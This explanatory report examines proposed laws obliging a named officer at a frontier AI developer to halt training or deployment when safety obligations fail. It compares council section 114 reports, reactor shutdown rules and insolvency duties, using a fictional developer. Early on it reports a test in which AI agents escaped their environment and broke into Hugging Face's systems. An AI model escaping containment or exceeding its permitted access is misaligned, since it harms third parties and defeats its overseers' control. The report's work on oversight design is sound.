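# Laws that would make a senior officer halt frontier AI work when safety obligations cannot be met

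## What an officer-triggered halt is and how it differs from other ways of stopping AI work

An officer-triggered halt is a stop to an organisation's work that takes legal effect because one of its named officers performs a statutory duty, without an order from a regulator, minister or court. Councils in England and Wales already work under such a rule. A council's chief finance officer must make a section 114 report when the council is likely to spend more than it has, and the report itself freezes new spending commitments. A similar duty for artificial intelligence (AI) would fall on a senior person inside a company that trains or deploys the most capable models, and would arise when the company cannot meet its safety obligations.

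### The work that a halt would stop

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training is the computing process that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on a large body of data, which takes weeks or months for the biggest models. Deployment means making the model available to people outside the company. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, such as having it write code or run experiments, and it often begins before release.

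A law that stopped only deployment would leave a good deal of risk in place, because models can also cause harm during testing. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 that involved about 1,200 AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as browsers and code. The agents got out of their closed test environment, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

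Lawmakers usually decide which companies a law covers by how much computation those companies use. California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places stricter duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Companies above such a threshold are called frontier developers.

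A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found a commitment to have such a framework in every one. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and comply with them. The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer's own promises thus become safety obligations, but the penalty for breaking them is a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Perez notes that nothing in SB 53 gives anyone authority to interrupt the model.

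### The five parts

An officer-triggered halt in the full sense has five parts.

1. A named officer. The statute attaches the duty to one post, so that an identifiable person holds it. A duty on "the company" leaves the staff to work out among themselves who should act.
2. A trigger. This is the state of affairs, or the officer's opinion of it, that makes the duty arise. Without one the officer has a discretion, and colleagues can press her to use it sparingly.
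3. A halt with legal effect. Once the officer acts, the law forbids specified work to continue, whatever the board would prefer. Whistleblowing differs on this point: SB 53 protects safety staff who report a danger from retaliation, as Kodama and Chen set out, but their report stops nothing.
4. A public notice. The officer starts the halt by publishing a statement, so outsiders learn of it at the same moment as the company's own engineers.
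5. A sanction for failing to act. An officer who sees that the trigger has arisen and stays silent faces a penalty. If silence cost her nothing, she would hold a power to halt and no real duty.

### One company, four ways to stop

Suppose Northmoor, a fictional frontier developer, is training a new model. Northmoor has promised in its safety framework that no unauthorised person can copy the weights of any model that reaches a stated level in tests of hacking skill. The new model will reach that level in about two weeks. An independent evaluator, an outside body that audits the company's safety practices, discovers that a contractor's account can copy the weights. Fixing this will take ten weeks.

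Northmoor's chief executive may voluntarily pause the training run. OpenAI made a voluntary pause in August 2026, when it stopped internal work on its Astra model that did not meet strengthened security controls. The chief executive answers to her board and investors for the decision, and she can reverse it at any time, such as when a competitor releases a better product.

Northmoor's engineers can end the run in minutes with a single command. This technical ability to shut a system down is often called a kill switch. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, the model and every derivative under their control, and to state in advance the conditions for doing so. CSIS found no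 such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York that it had reviewed by June 2026. The idea returned to Congress a month later in the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Every other way of stopping Northmoor's run depends on this ability, but having it does not oblige anyone to use it.

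If the evaluator's findings reach a regulator with suitable powers, the regulator can issue an outside order telling Northmoor to stop. The American government in effect issued such an order in June 2026, when an export-control directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Unlike a voluntary pause, an outside order binds the company. But officials must first learn of the problem and satisfy themselves that it is serious, and Northmoor has two weeks.

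Under an officer-triggered halt, the law would require Northmoor's head of safety to publish a notice if she concluded from the evaluator's findings that the company could not keep its promise on the weights. Once she published it, continuing the run would be illegal, and the chief executive could not overrule the notice. No government official would need to know about the problem beforehand. If she reached that conclusion and kept quiet, she would be breaking the law herself.

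### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Northmoor's difficulty would matter less if companies and authorities already stopped dangerous systems reliably. Perez tried to measure whether they do, using the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a non-profit group's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He set aside 80 incidents for developing his method and had two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements by rules he had registered beforehand and used his own judgement in the hard cases. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

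Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, the largest group, such as a developer withdrawing its own product. Agencies and other executive bodies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and a built-in technical cut-off worked in only 32 cases. Companies therefore stopped harmful systems more often than any other single kind of actor, and an officer-triggered halt would make that kind of decision a duty.

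Perez then looked at what was missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340 of them, somebody could have used an available stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, and he attributed the gap to law or institutions in 506 cases and to technology in 126. But most gaps were technical for the systems that most worry people who study catastrophic risk: 30 of 35 where the system was agentic, and 51 of 64 where the harm was physical. A legal duty would have achieved little where the gap was technical, because the officer would have had no working way to stop the system. However, only six of the 30 agentic cases involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

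These numbers are less reliable because language models coded the incidents. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Even where the models agreed, Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases and changed the result in five. The large legal share also depends on his rule that harms from deepfakes and similar AI-generated content on platforms count as legal gaps. Claude cited that rule in its stated reasons for 331 of the 506 cases. The finding that about 80% of incidents had no stop is more reliable, because the share was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout.

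One of the disagreements bears directly on Northmoor. In 273 of the 972 incidents, the models' answers split on whether a stop was available when an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available. The 506 may therefore leave out some cases in which an insider could have stopped the system but had no duty to.

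The database collects publicly reported harms from deployed systems, so it will rarely include a company that quietly stops a model before it causes harm, and it contains almost no evidence about halts to training or internal use.

### What AI law now requires

Perez also surveyed forty instruments of AI governance, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and developers' own frameworks. He looked for three kinds of binding requirement: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a rule that developers build in the capacity to halt. Seven instruments contain at least one. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots. Counting those as one entry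 would make the result seven out of twenty-eight.

Perez concludes that none of the seven instruments is complete and identifies three gaps. The first is coordination. An agent's program and the model behind it often run on different firms' servers, and stopping one leaves the other running, yet no instrument provides for a halt at several sites at once. The second is preservation. Only China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services require a provider that stops its service to store the relevant records. The third is restarting. No instrument specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. A statute for Northmoor's head of safety would have to fill the same gaps.

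Some provisions in these instruments require a firm to stop without waiting for an order, and they are the existing rules most similar to an officer-triggered halt. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to consider its high-risk system in breach of the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. An organisation that uses such a system must suspend its use if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The Chinese measures require a provider that discovers a major security threat in its service to limit the service's functions or stop providing it.

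All of these duties fall on the firm. None names an officer or uses a published notice to start the halt. Perez's main criticism of provisions like the EU's is that the party that must stop also decides whether the condition for stopping has been met. The same criticism applies to an officer-triggered halt, since the officer works for the company. Personal liability and a public notice would weaken that criticism, but the decision would still not be made by someone independent of the company.

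No law placing such a duty on a named officer of an AI developer appears among Perez's forty instruments or in press coverage up to 1 December 2026, though a little-noticed bill could exist. The proposals that drew attention that autumn would give the decision to halt to someone outside the company. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, and the draft described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) would give it to a federal judge. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports on an outline by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which a government authority could block unsafe models.

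## How a council finance officer stops new spending

Every council in England and Wales must put one officer in charge of its financial affairs. Under the Local Government Finance Act 1988, this person is known as the chief finance officer and must belong to a recognised accountancy body. Sections 114 to 116 set out when the officer must report a problem, what stops when the officer does, and how the stop ends.

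The law firm Pinsent Masons (2023) traces these sections to the "rate-capping" disputes of 1985, when several councils resisted central limits on local taxes and delayed setting their budgets. Parliament wanted to leave no doubt about a finance officer's responsibilities in such a dispute. Richard Harbord, who sat on the working party that made recommendations for the drafting, recalls a more modest aim in *The responsibilities of the section 151 officer*. By 1988 a growing number of finance officers no longer belonged to their council's senior management team, and the report was meant to get their views to the full council before it took a decision. The working party expected reports to be about particular projects and did not expect them to be widely used.

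### What makes the officer report

The first of two main triggers is unlawful conduct. Under section 114, the officer must report if it appears to her that the council has made, or is about to make, a decision that involves unlawful spending. She must also report if the council appears to be starting an unlawful course of action likely to cause it a loss, or to be about to make an unlawful entry in its accounts. In many councils, a cabinet of leading councillors makes most decisions, and section 114A applies the same duty to the cabinet's conduct.

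Two senior officers at Barnet, a London borough, issued a section 114 report in January 2025. Local Government Lawyer's *Officers jointly issue section 114 report over "unlawful" pension fund payments* recounts that they could find no record that anyone had authorised a payment of about £20.5 million into the council's pension fund in April 2020. They concluded that this payment, and a series of later payments to and from the fund, appeared to be unlawful. Their report did not stop the council's other spending, but the pension fund withheld a last repayment of £7.8 million until councillors had considered the matter. The council had learned of the problem only in 2024, and the duty to report could not arise earlier because it depends on what appears to the officer.

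The second trigger is a likely shortfall. The officer must report if it appears to her that the council's spending in a financial year, including proposed spending, is likely to exceed the resources available to meet it. Those resources include borrowed money. She does not have to wait until the money runs out, and no auditor, councillor or minister has to agree with her forecast. Once she forms the opinion, she has no discretion, because the Act states that she "shall make a report". But it sets no deadline for forming the opinion or making the report.

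Before reporting unlawful conduct, the finance officer must, so far as practicable, consult the council's chief executive and its monitoring officer, who is responsible for the legality of the council's actions. She does not have to consult them before reporting a shortfall, but Paul Turner, the monitoring officer of Essex County Council, thinks she would be well advised to. She must make either report personally unless she is ill or absent, when a member of staff she has nominated makes it. The council must give her whatever staff and resources she considers sufficient for the task.

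She then sends copies of the report to the council's external auditor and every councillor. Section 114 does not require her to publish it or inform the government, though it is unlikely to stay private once every councillor has it.

### What stops, and for how long

The freeze, which the Act calls the prohibition period, begins on the day the copies go out. The council has 21 days, counting that day, to meet and decide whether it agrees with the report and what it will do. For a shortfall, the full council must meet and cannot delegate the decision to a committee. The council must tell its auditor when the meeting will take place and, afterwards, what it decided. The freeze lasts through the first business day after the meeting.

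If councillors miss the deadline, the prohibition period continues until they have met, so they cannot end the freeze by delaying the meeting. Once they meet, the freeze ends on the next business day whatever they decide, even if they reject the report. The finance officer can make the council stop and consider her opinion, but she cannot make it adopt a different budget. If the shortfall remains, she has to report again.

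After a report on unlawful conduct, the council may not pursue that conduct during the prohibition period. If it does and makes a payment as a result, the law treats it as having had no power to pay, even if a contract required the payment.

After a report on a shortfall, the council may not enter into any new agreement that might involve spending at any time. If it does, the law treats it as having had no power to sign. Suppliers would have good reason to fear that no court would enforce such a contract, so they would want to check before signing, and the sanction works through this caution. Sections 114 to 116 contain no fine for a council that breaks the freeze and no penalty for a finance officer who fails to make a required report. The council version therefore lacks one of the five parts of a full officer-triggered halt, the penalty for failing to report. Another part, public notice,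 is given in practice, but these sections do not require it.

The officer may permit a new agreement if she considers it likely to stop the situation getting worse, improve it, or prevent it from recurring. She must give permission in writing, name the ground and explain why she thinks it applies. The original 1988 text did not include this power, which Parliament added with effect from 18 September 2003. Until then, a council under a freeze could not lawfully sign even a contract that would have saved it money. An absolute halt on AI work would cause the same problem. Northmoor, the fictional developer with the insecure weights, might need to hire a security firm and run tests on the new model before it could safely resume.

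### Why the council is not bankrupt

Insolvency law does not apply to councils, as Local Government Lawyer noted after Birmingham's report in 2023, although newspapers commonly describe a council that has received a shortfall report as bankrupt. The council must go on paying what it owes. Contracts it signed before the report continue, including employment contracts, so staff keep their jobs and wages. DWF's *Local government finance* (2025), a law firm's guide, compares the report to a listed company's profits warning. Turner points out that the usual name, "section 114 notice", is wrong because the Act refers throughout to a report.

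Section 115 forbids new agreements but leaves existing spending alone, and it makes no automatic exception for services that the law requires. It differs on both points from another common account, in which the report stops all spending except on those services. The council still has to fulfil its legal duties, so if it needs a new contract to place a child in care, the finance officer must find a ground for permitting it. All three grounds concern the situation that led to the report, not the child's needs. She would presumably reason that leaving the child without care would cost the council more in the end.

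The statutory freeze is also much shorter than most people suppose. Turner explains that all statutory controls on spending end once the council has considered the report. Any later controls are the council's own, and Pinsent Masons found that most councils set up a panel, chaired by the finance officer, to control new expenditure for some time. Turner advises councils to adopt such controls formally at the meeting. He regrets that many do not, which leaves staff confused about whether the section still applies. Northamptonshire seems to have been confused too. It received a report in July 2018 and announced that it would "lift" the notice in March 2019, by which time the statutory freeze should have been over for about seven months.

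Northmoor needs ten weeks to secure its weights. If Parliament or Congress copied section 115 without changes, Northmoor's board could meet within three weeks, disagree with the head of safety, and lawfully resume training one business day later.

DWF has seen a growing number of commercial contracts under which a finance officer's report lets the other party terminate or forces the council to give up its shares in a joint venture. The firm considers such clauses a mistake because they treat a warning as insolvency. The clauses also make reporting more damaging to the council, and the finance officer will know this when she decides whether a shortfall is "likely".

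### The record since 1988

There are 17 known reports up to November 2023. Six came between 1988 and 2002, from Brent, Lambeth, Camden, Hillingdon, Hackney and Milton Keynes. The next two came in 2018, both from Northamptonshire. Nine more followed between 2020 and 2023: three in Croydon, two in Nottingham, and one each in Slough, Thurrock, Woking and Birmingham. Three of the 17 did not concern a shortfall. Two of those dealt with unlawful spending, and the third was meant to force councillors to authorise money for the poll tax, a local tax of the period.

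Counts vary because there is no official register that everyone uses. The Institute for Government's *Local government section 114 (bankruptcy) notices* counts 14. Its count starts in 2000, leaves out Milton Keynes, and includes a report from Northumberland about unlawful expenses that is missing from the count of 17. Both counts predate Barnet's report.

Hackney's report of October 2000 illustrates what the statutory freeze adds to a voluntary one. The council had imposed its own spending moratorium in September 1999. Its managing director, Max Caller, later said staff had "not understood, ignored or subverted" earlier attempts to save money, including a decision to stop hiring permanent employees. The budget assumed the council would collect 96% of the local tax due, but it was collecting about 65%. The report forecast a £15.5 million gap. Councillors approved urgent cuts on 6 November,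 the last of their 21 days.

The gap between 2002 and 2018 could mean that the duty worked so well that officers rarely had to use it, or that they avoided using it. It is hard to tell which, because circumstances also changed. Pinsent Masons notes that external auditors used to examine councils much more intensively and could catch problems early. The Institute for Government calculates that funding for English councils fell by 10.2% in real terms between 2009/10 and 2021/22, while demand for social care rose. Some councils borrowed heavily to buy commercial property and got into difficulty when interest rates rose. The Institute also finds some financial mismanagement in every council that has reported, and no link with the party in power.

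### Croydon and Birmingham

Croydon, in south London, was one of the councils that had borrowed to invest. It had put £545 million into property, including £30 million for a hotel and £46 million for a retail park. Both closed during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the hotel went into administration in June 2020. In August the finance director, Lisa Taylor, warned that she could not guarantee that the council would avoid effective bankruptcy.

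By early September the council had drafted a section 114 report, but it did not issue it because it was still discussing a possible solution with the ministry responsible for local government. The chief executive had resigned in August. In October the leader, the deputy leader and the cabinet member for finance also resigned, and the secretary of state ordered a review of the council's finances. Taylor issued the report on 11 November. By then Croydon expected to overspend by about £60 million that year and had debts of £1.5 billion.

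For about nine weeks, therefore, the council could sign new agreements without the permission that section 115 would have required. Taylor may not have broken the law, because the test is whether spending is likely to exceed resources, including borrowed money, and a deal with the ministry might have supplied the money. But an officer who has a report in draft presumably already thinks a shortfall quite likely. The Act doesn't settle the point, since it allows the officer to wait as long as she can honestly say that the outcome is open.

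Councillors met on 1 December, the last day the Act allowed, and failed to agree a balanced budget. The freeze would have expired at the end of 2 December, but Taylor issued a second report that day, so spending stayed frozen. She forecast an overspend of £66 million and wrote that a balanced budget was now impossible "without external support". The council asked the government for a £134 million loan and prepared to reduce its services to the legal minimum. Its plans included cuts to its 13 libraries and nine children's centres, and the closure or sale of 35 buildings.

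A third report followed in November 2022, when Croydon projected a deficit of £130 million. The government let it raise council tax by 15% the next year, three times the normal limit, and in July 2023 gave an outside panel the power to direct the council. The freezes had stopped new commitments and made councillors acknowledge the figures, but they did nothing to close such a large deficit.

Birmingham's report of 5 September 2023 concerned a deficit of about £87 million. The main cause was a liability to staff, mostly women, whom the council had paid less than they were due. The council put this liability at between £650 million and £760 million, growing by up to £14 million a month. A failed IT system further damaged the council's finances. The council had reportedly been working under equivalent spending controls for two months before the report. Yet its leader, who was on holiday abroad,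 said he had no prior notice of the report, and the Act did not entitle him to any. Two weeks later the government set out its plan to send in commissioners. According to Pinsent Masons, their powers would include hiring and dismissing the chief finance officer.

### Waiting, and support that removes the need to report

Hardly anyone seems to have studied how much pressure finance officers face to hold back a report, or how often they give in. The evidence consists mainly of single cases such as Croydon's. In a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Levelling Up, Housing & Communities*, the government said that any decision to report is made locally and that ministers are ready to talk to a council with concerns. Such talks may well solve the problem, but they also give an officer a respectable reason to delay reporting.

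Brighton and Hove shows how much discretion the officer has. In January 2026 the council's auditors, Grant Thornton, warned that without "urgent clarity and decisive action" its next budget faced a serious threat of a section 114 report. The draft budget had a gap of £12.4 million. According to *Auditor prompts key budget risk questions from councillors* (Booker-Lewis, 2026), the finance director replied that he would report only if the council could not set a balanced budget and could not manage its finances within the year. That sounds like a stricter test than "likely to exceed", although a gap in a draft budget does not prove a shortfall, because councillors may still close it. The auditors could press him, but the legal test depended on his opinion.

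The bigger change since 2023 has been in government support. Under a scheme called Exceptional Financial Support, ministers let a council pay day-to-day costs with capital funds, meaning loans and the proceeds of selling assets, which it must normally keep for buildings and other lasting investments. If the council may count an extra £50 million as available resources, and its spending therefore no longer exceeds them, the trigger is not met and the finance officer has nothing to report, even though the council has not cut its costs.

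The scheme has grown every year. The government supported 19 councils in 2024-25 and 30 the next year, when support totalled £1.5 billion. Peters (2026), in *Exceptional Financial Support increases*, puts the 2026-27 figures at 37 authorities and £1.9 billion. In the Local Government Association's *Council budget setting survey 2026/27*, 34% of councils had applied for support for 2026-27 or thought they were likely to apply in the following two years. Among councils that had already received support, about 77% of the money was borrowing, which they must repay with interest.

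The Institute for Government concedes that nobody can prove how many reports the scheme has prevented, but it makes a good case that there were some. In its example, Somerset's finance officer wrote that the council could not balance its 2024/25 budget without the scheme's support of up to £76.9 million. Without that support, the officer would have had to report. Somerset avoided a freeze and kept its services running, but its underlying financial problems remained. According to *New blow to Somerset Council's finances as government issues formal notice*, ministers wrote to the council in July 2026 about its "fragile financial position", and the council was still hoping to manage without support in 2027-28.

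A similar weakness could undo a halt on AI work. The finance officer compares a council's spending with its resources, and the government can change the figure for resources. Northmoor's head of safety would compare the company's security with a promise the company wrote in its own safety framework. If the law let Northmoor weaken that promise the week before the deadline, she would have nothing to report either.

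### Two other ways to restrain public spending

British government departments have a weaker version of the same idea. The most senior civil servant in a department is usually its accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for how the department uses its money. She should object in writing if a minister wants to spend money without proper legal authority, in breach of the standards Parliament expects, for poor value, or on something the department cannot deliver. The minister may overrule her with a written order called a ministerial direction. The department must publish the direction no later than its next annual accounts and send copies to the Treasury and the head of the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

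Ministers issued 104 directions between 1990 and April 2024, with about a quarter from 2020 to 2022 and none from 2011 to 2014. The sums ranged from £500 of travel costs to tens of billions of pounds in the financial crisis and the pandemic. Each direction records an objection that failed to stop the spending, so the count excludes plans that ministers dropped or changed after a warning. Former civil servants say that just threatening to ask for a direction can make people think more carefully.

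The National Audit Office was more critical in *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016). It identified projects whose value for money was in serious doubt but for which no accounting officer had sought a direction, including FiReControl, a failed attempt to reorganise the fire service's control rooms. Some civil servants feared that a request would look like a breakdown in their relationship with the minister or an attempt to block policy. The Office also noted that accounting officers, unlike council finance officers, had no statutory duty to report their concerns. Such a duty helps an officer because she can tell her superior that the law requires her to report.

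At Northmoor, this design would let the chief executive continue the training run after the head of safety objected, if he signed and published an order to do so. He would then be publicly responsible for the decision. But the run would continue with the weights still exposed, so this would not be an officer-triggered halt.

In the United States, the Antideficiency Act bars every federal officer and employee from spending or committing more money than Congress has provided for the purpose, or committing money before Congress has provided it. The ban always applies, so nobody has to declare a crisis for it to take effect. Because of the ban, much of the federal government shuts down when Congress fails to pass its spending bills, though work may continue in emergencies that involve human life or the protection of property.

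An employee who breaks the rule faces discipline, which can mean suspension without pay or dismissal. Breaking it knowingly and wilfully is a crime, punishable by up to a $5,000 fine and two years in prison. The head of the agency must immediately report every violation to the President and Congress. Prosecutions are almost unheard of, so in practice employees risk discipline and embarrassment.

The American rule penalises anyone who goes on spending, whereas the British rule gives the finance officer a duty to raise the alarm. An AI version of the American rule would make it an offence for anyone at Northmoor to continue the run while the weights were insecure, so it would not depend on one officer's courage. However, a federal employee can look up how much Congress has provided, while an engineer at Northmoor would need someone with the evidence and the authority to interpret it to tell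 her whether a contractor's account makes the weights insecure.

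## How a company differs from a council, and private operators that must already stop themselves

Unlike a council, which cannot leave its district, a frontier developer can move its computing to another country. It also has competitors and can go out of business. Some of these differences would make a compulsory halt more expensive or easier to escape, but others matter less than they seem to.

### What changes when the halted body is a company

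The largest difference is that a company can become insolvent, whereas a council under a shortfall report keeps its tax income and its legal existence. Local Government Lawyer points out that insolvency law does apply to any company the council owns, and that a council in difficulty is unlikely to put more cash into one. Northmoor would be in the position of that company. It must pay for its staff and data centres during the ten weeks of repairs, and investors may refuse to provide more money until training resumes. The risk of insolvency makes the duty costlier. It also weakens the duty, because a head of safety who thinks a notice will ruin the company has a strong motive to decide that the trigger has not quite been met.

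Insolvency could create a new danger as well, because Northmoor's weights would be among its most valuable assets. German insolvency proceedings are meant to satisfy creditors by selling the debtor's assets or by agreeing another arrangement, according to the translation in Schultze & Braun's *Insolvency Code* (2024). An administrator might therefore sell the weights to a buyer whose security is no better than Northmoor's. A halt law would have to specify who guards the weights of a developer that fails.

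Councils can also expect government help. Ministers gave Thurrock, which reported in December 2022, provisional financial support on condition that it drew up an improvement and recovery plan. A government might rescue a developer it considered strategically important, but Northmoor's head of safety could not count on that, so a halt would harm her company more than it would a council. A rescue also could not remove the need for a halt, because money alone will not make Northmoor's weights secure by next week.

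The law requires councils to provide certain services, and a complete stop would leave vulnerable people without them. Nobody has a legal right to Northmoor's next model, so it is easier to make a company halt training than to make a council halt its work. Halting a deployed model is harder. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, had gone only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, as Perez recounts. The withdrawal left people whose job was to fix software flaws without a tool that was good at finding them.

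Company directors also have duties to shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, so Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. This allows the directors to accept the cost of a halt but does not oblige them to order one. A statute would oblige them, and shareholders cannot require directors to break the law. The duties to shareholders therefore matter little when the law plainly requires a halt, but in a doubtful case the directors could press the head of safety to wait and honestly believe they were doing their job.

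Competition gives a company even more to lose from a halt, and the company can evade one more easily if it can move work abroad. Even so, reactor operators, medicine manufacturers and the directors of insolvent companies already have legal duties to stop their own operations.

### Nuclear reactors

An American nuclear power plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licence includes technical specifications, which set detailed conditions for operating the reactor. The operator proposes them based on its own safety analysis, much as Northmoor writes its own safety framework. Once they are in the licence, the operator needs the NRC's approval to change them, so it cannot loosen a limit on its own shortly before it expects to break it.

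Many of the specifications are limiting conditions for operation, which set the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires. Under the federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, when a reactor does not meet such a condition, the operator must shut it down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit, without waiting for an order from the NRC.

A leak of cooling water shows how this works. The NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse-designed reactors, which individual plants adapt, permit no leak through the metal wall of the cooling system. They permit up to 10 gallons a minute from a known source such as a valve seal, but only 1 gallon a minute from an unknown source. Operators typically calculate the leakage at least every 72 hours by comparing the water they put in with the water they can account for. Suppose that at 8 a.m. they find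 1.4 gallons a minute escaping from an unknown source.

1. The operators have four hours, until noon, to bring the leakage within the limits. They can reduce the leak or find where it comes from, since the limit for a known source is higher.
2. If they have not succeeded by noon, they have six more hours to put the reactor in hot standby. By 6 p.m. the chain reaction must have stopped, although the cooling water is still very hot.
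3. By midnight, 12 hours after the first deadline passed, the reactor must be in hot shutdown, a cooler state.

The operators need not finish this sequence if they bring the leakage back within its limits. Leakage inside a steam generator has its own limit of 150 gallons a day. If it exceeds that limit, the model specifications allow no time for repairs, and the six hours begin immediately.

Deadlines are shorter for more dangerous faults. Operators have one hour to repair a fault in the containment, the structure that would hold radioactive material in after an accident. They have 72 hours to repair one of the two emergency cooling systems, and 30 days to repair one of the leak detectors if they check the leakage daily in the meantime. When the specifications provide no remedy for a fault, operators must begin to act within an hour and reach hot standby within seven hours, hot shutdown within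 13 and cold shutdown within 37.

The NRC's 1980 version of the default rule gave operators only one hour to reach hot standby. The current rule presumably allows more time because a shutdown has dangers of its own. The NRC's *Issue 59* compared the risk of shutting down while safety equipment was out of order with the risk of continuing to run. The result depended on how often a shutdown would interrupt the plant's main water supply while its emergency cooling was impaired.

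Northmoor's engineers could work to a similar schedule. A specification might give them 48 hours to close any route by which an unauthorised person could copy the weights, and require them to stop the run if they failed. They might have 30 days to fix a less serious fault, such as a gap in the access logs.

There is good evidence that reactor operators use both options. At 12:07 p.m. on 10 September 2025, operators at Oconee in South Carolina declared the lowest class of emergency because of a leak of 26 gallons a minute, according to NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 10, 2025* (2025). They traced the leak to a filter, isolated it and ended the emergency at 1:53 p.m., with the reactor still at full power. In October 2023, staff at Krško in Slovenia decided to shut down their reactor as a precaution, even though its leak was within limits, according to *Krško nuclear power plant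 shut down, location of the leak identified* (2023) by SNSA, the country's nuclear regulator. They began to reduce power at 11 p.m. and had shut down the reactor by 5:30 the next morning.

Under a separate rule in the eCFR, American operators must also report every shutdown that their specifications required. They report their own breaches too. NRC's *Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance* includes a report that the operator of Callaway in Missouri filed in October 2024. Part of the control room's air conditioning and an emergency diesel generator had been out of order at the same time, which the plant's specifications prohibited.

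An operator cannot respond to a fault it has not found. In May 2026 the Cofrentes plant in Spain reported that several valves that close off its main steam lines had been out of order for longer than the plant's specifications allowed. Staff discovered this when the reactor was already in cold shutdown, according to Laka Foundation's *Inoperability of the main steam lines isolation valves (MSIV)*. The event rated 2 on an international scale that runs up to 7.

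The worst American case was at Davis-Besse in Ohio. The plant's specifications prohibited any leak through the wall of the cooling system, but the operator ran the reactor with such a leak between May 2000 and February 2002, according to the notice of violation quoted in FENOC's *Reply to Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties*. The leaking water corroded a hole the size of a football in the top of the reactor vessel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Davis-Besse Leaked Reactor Cooling Water, Again* estimates that the leakage and corrosion went on for six years before anyone noticed the damage in March 2002.

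In *EA-05-071*, the NRC concluded that the operator had wilfully given it incomplete and inaccurate information, which helped to keep the plant running, and proposed a $5.45 million penalty. A limit of zero could hardly have been clearer, but it failed because the duty to stop depended on a company that had not looked closely enough and had misinformed its regulator. Northmoor's evaluator found the contractor's account, but a developer that hired no evaluator might have missed it.

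### Insolvent companies

When a German company cannot pay its debts, its directors must ask a court to open insolvency proceedings. Section 15a of the Insolvency Code places this duty on each member of the company's management body rather than on the company as a whole.

If a machine manufacturer becomes unable to pay its bills on 1 March, its directors must apply for insolvency proceedings without undue delay, and by 22 March, three weeks later, at the latest. They may not wait until then if rescue is already hopeless. The limit is six weeks if the company is instead overindebted, which means that its assets no longer cover its liabilities and it is not substantially likely to keep operating for the next twelve months.

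From 1 March, even before they apply, the directors may make only payments that a prudent manager would make. Ordinary payments that keep the business running generally qualify, provided the directors are working to end the insolvency or preparing the application. If they miss the deadline, they generally may not make even ordinary payments, and they may have to repay the money themselves. A shareholder resolution does not excuse them from repaying money that creditors need. Northmoor's head of safety would want the same rule, because it would give her a reason to refuse if the owners told her to stay silent.

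Any director can apply alone by satisfying the court that the company is insolvent. The court then hears the other directors. It may appoint a preliminary administrator. If it also forbids the company to dispose of its assets, the administrator takes control and must normally keep the business going until the court decides whether to open full proceedings. The German duty therefore changes who runs the company but does not usually stop its work. Applied to Northmoor, it would hand the run to an outsider who could order the repairs and decide whether to continue.

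A duty copied from the German rule on unpaid debts would come too late for Northmoor. Under the German rule, a company that is likely to become unable to pay its debts within about 24 months may apply for insolvency proceedings, but it does not have to. Northmoor has not broken its promise yet, because the model will not reach the dangerous level for another two weeks. Its head of safety could therefore wait until a dangerous model's weights were already exposed, whereas a council finance officer must act on a forecast.

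Directors who apply late for insolvency proceedings risk up to three years in prison, but it is hard to establish how many do. Somebody has to work out afterwards when the company became insolvent, often from the accounts those directors kept.

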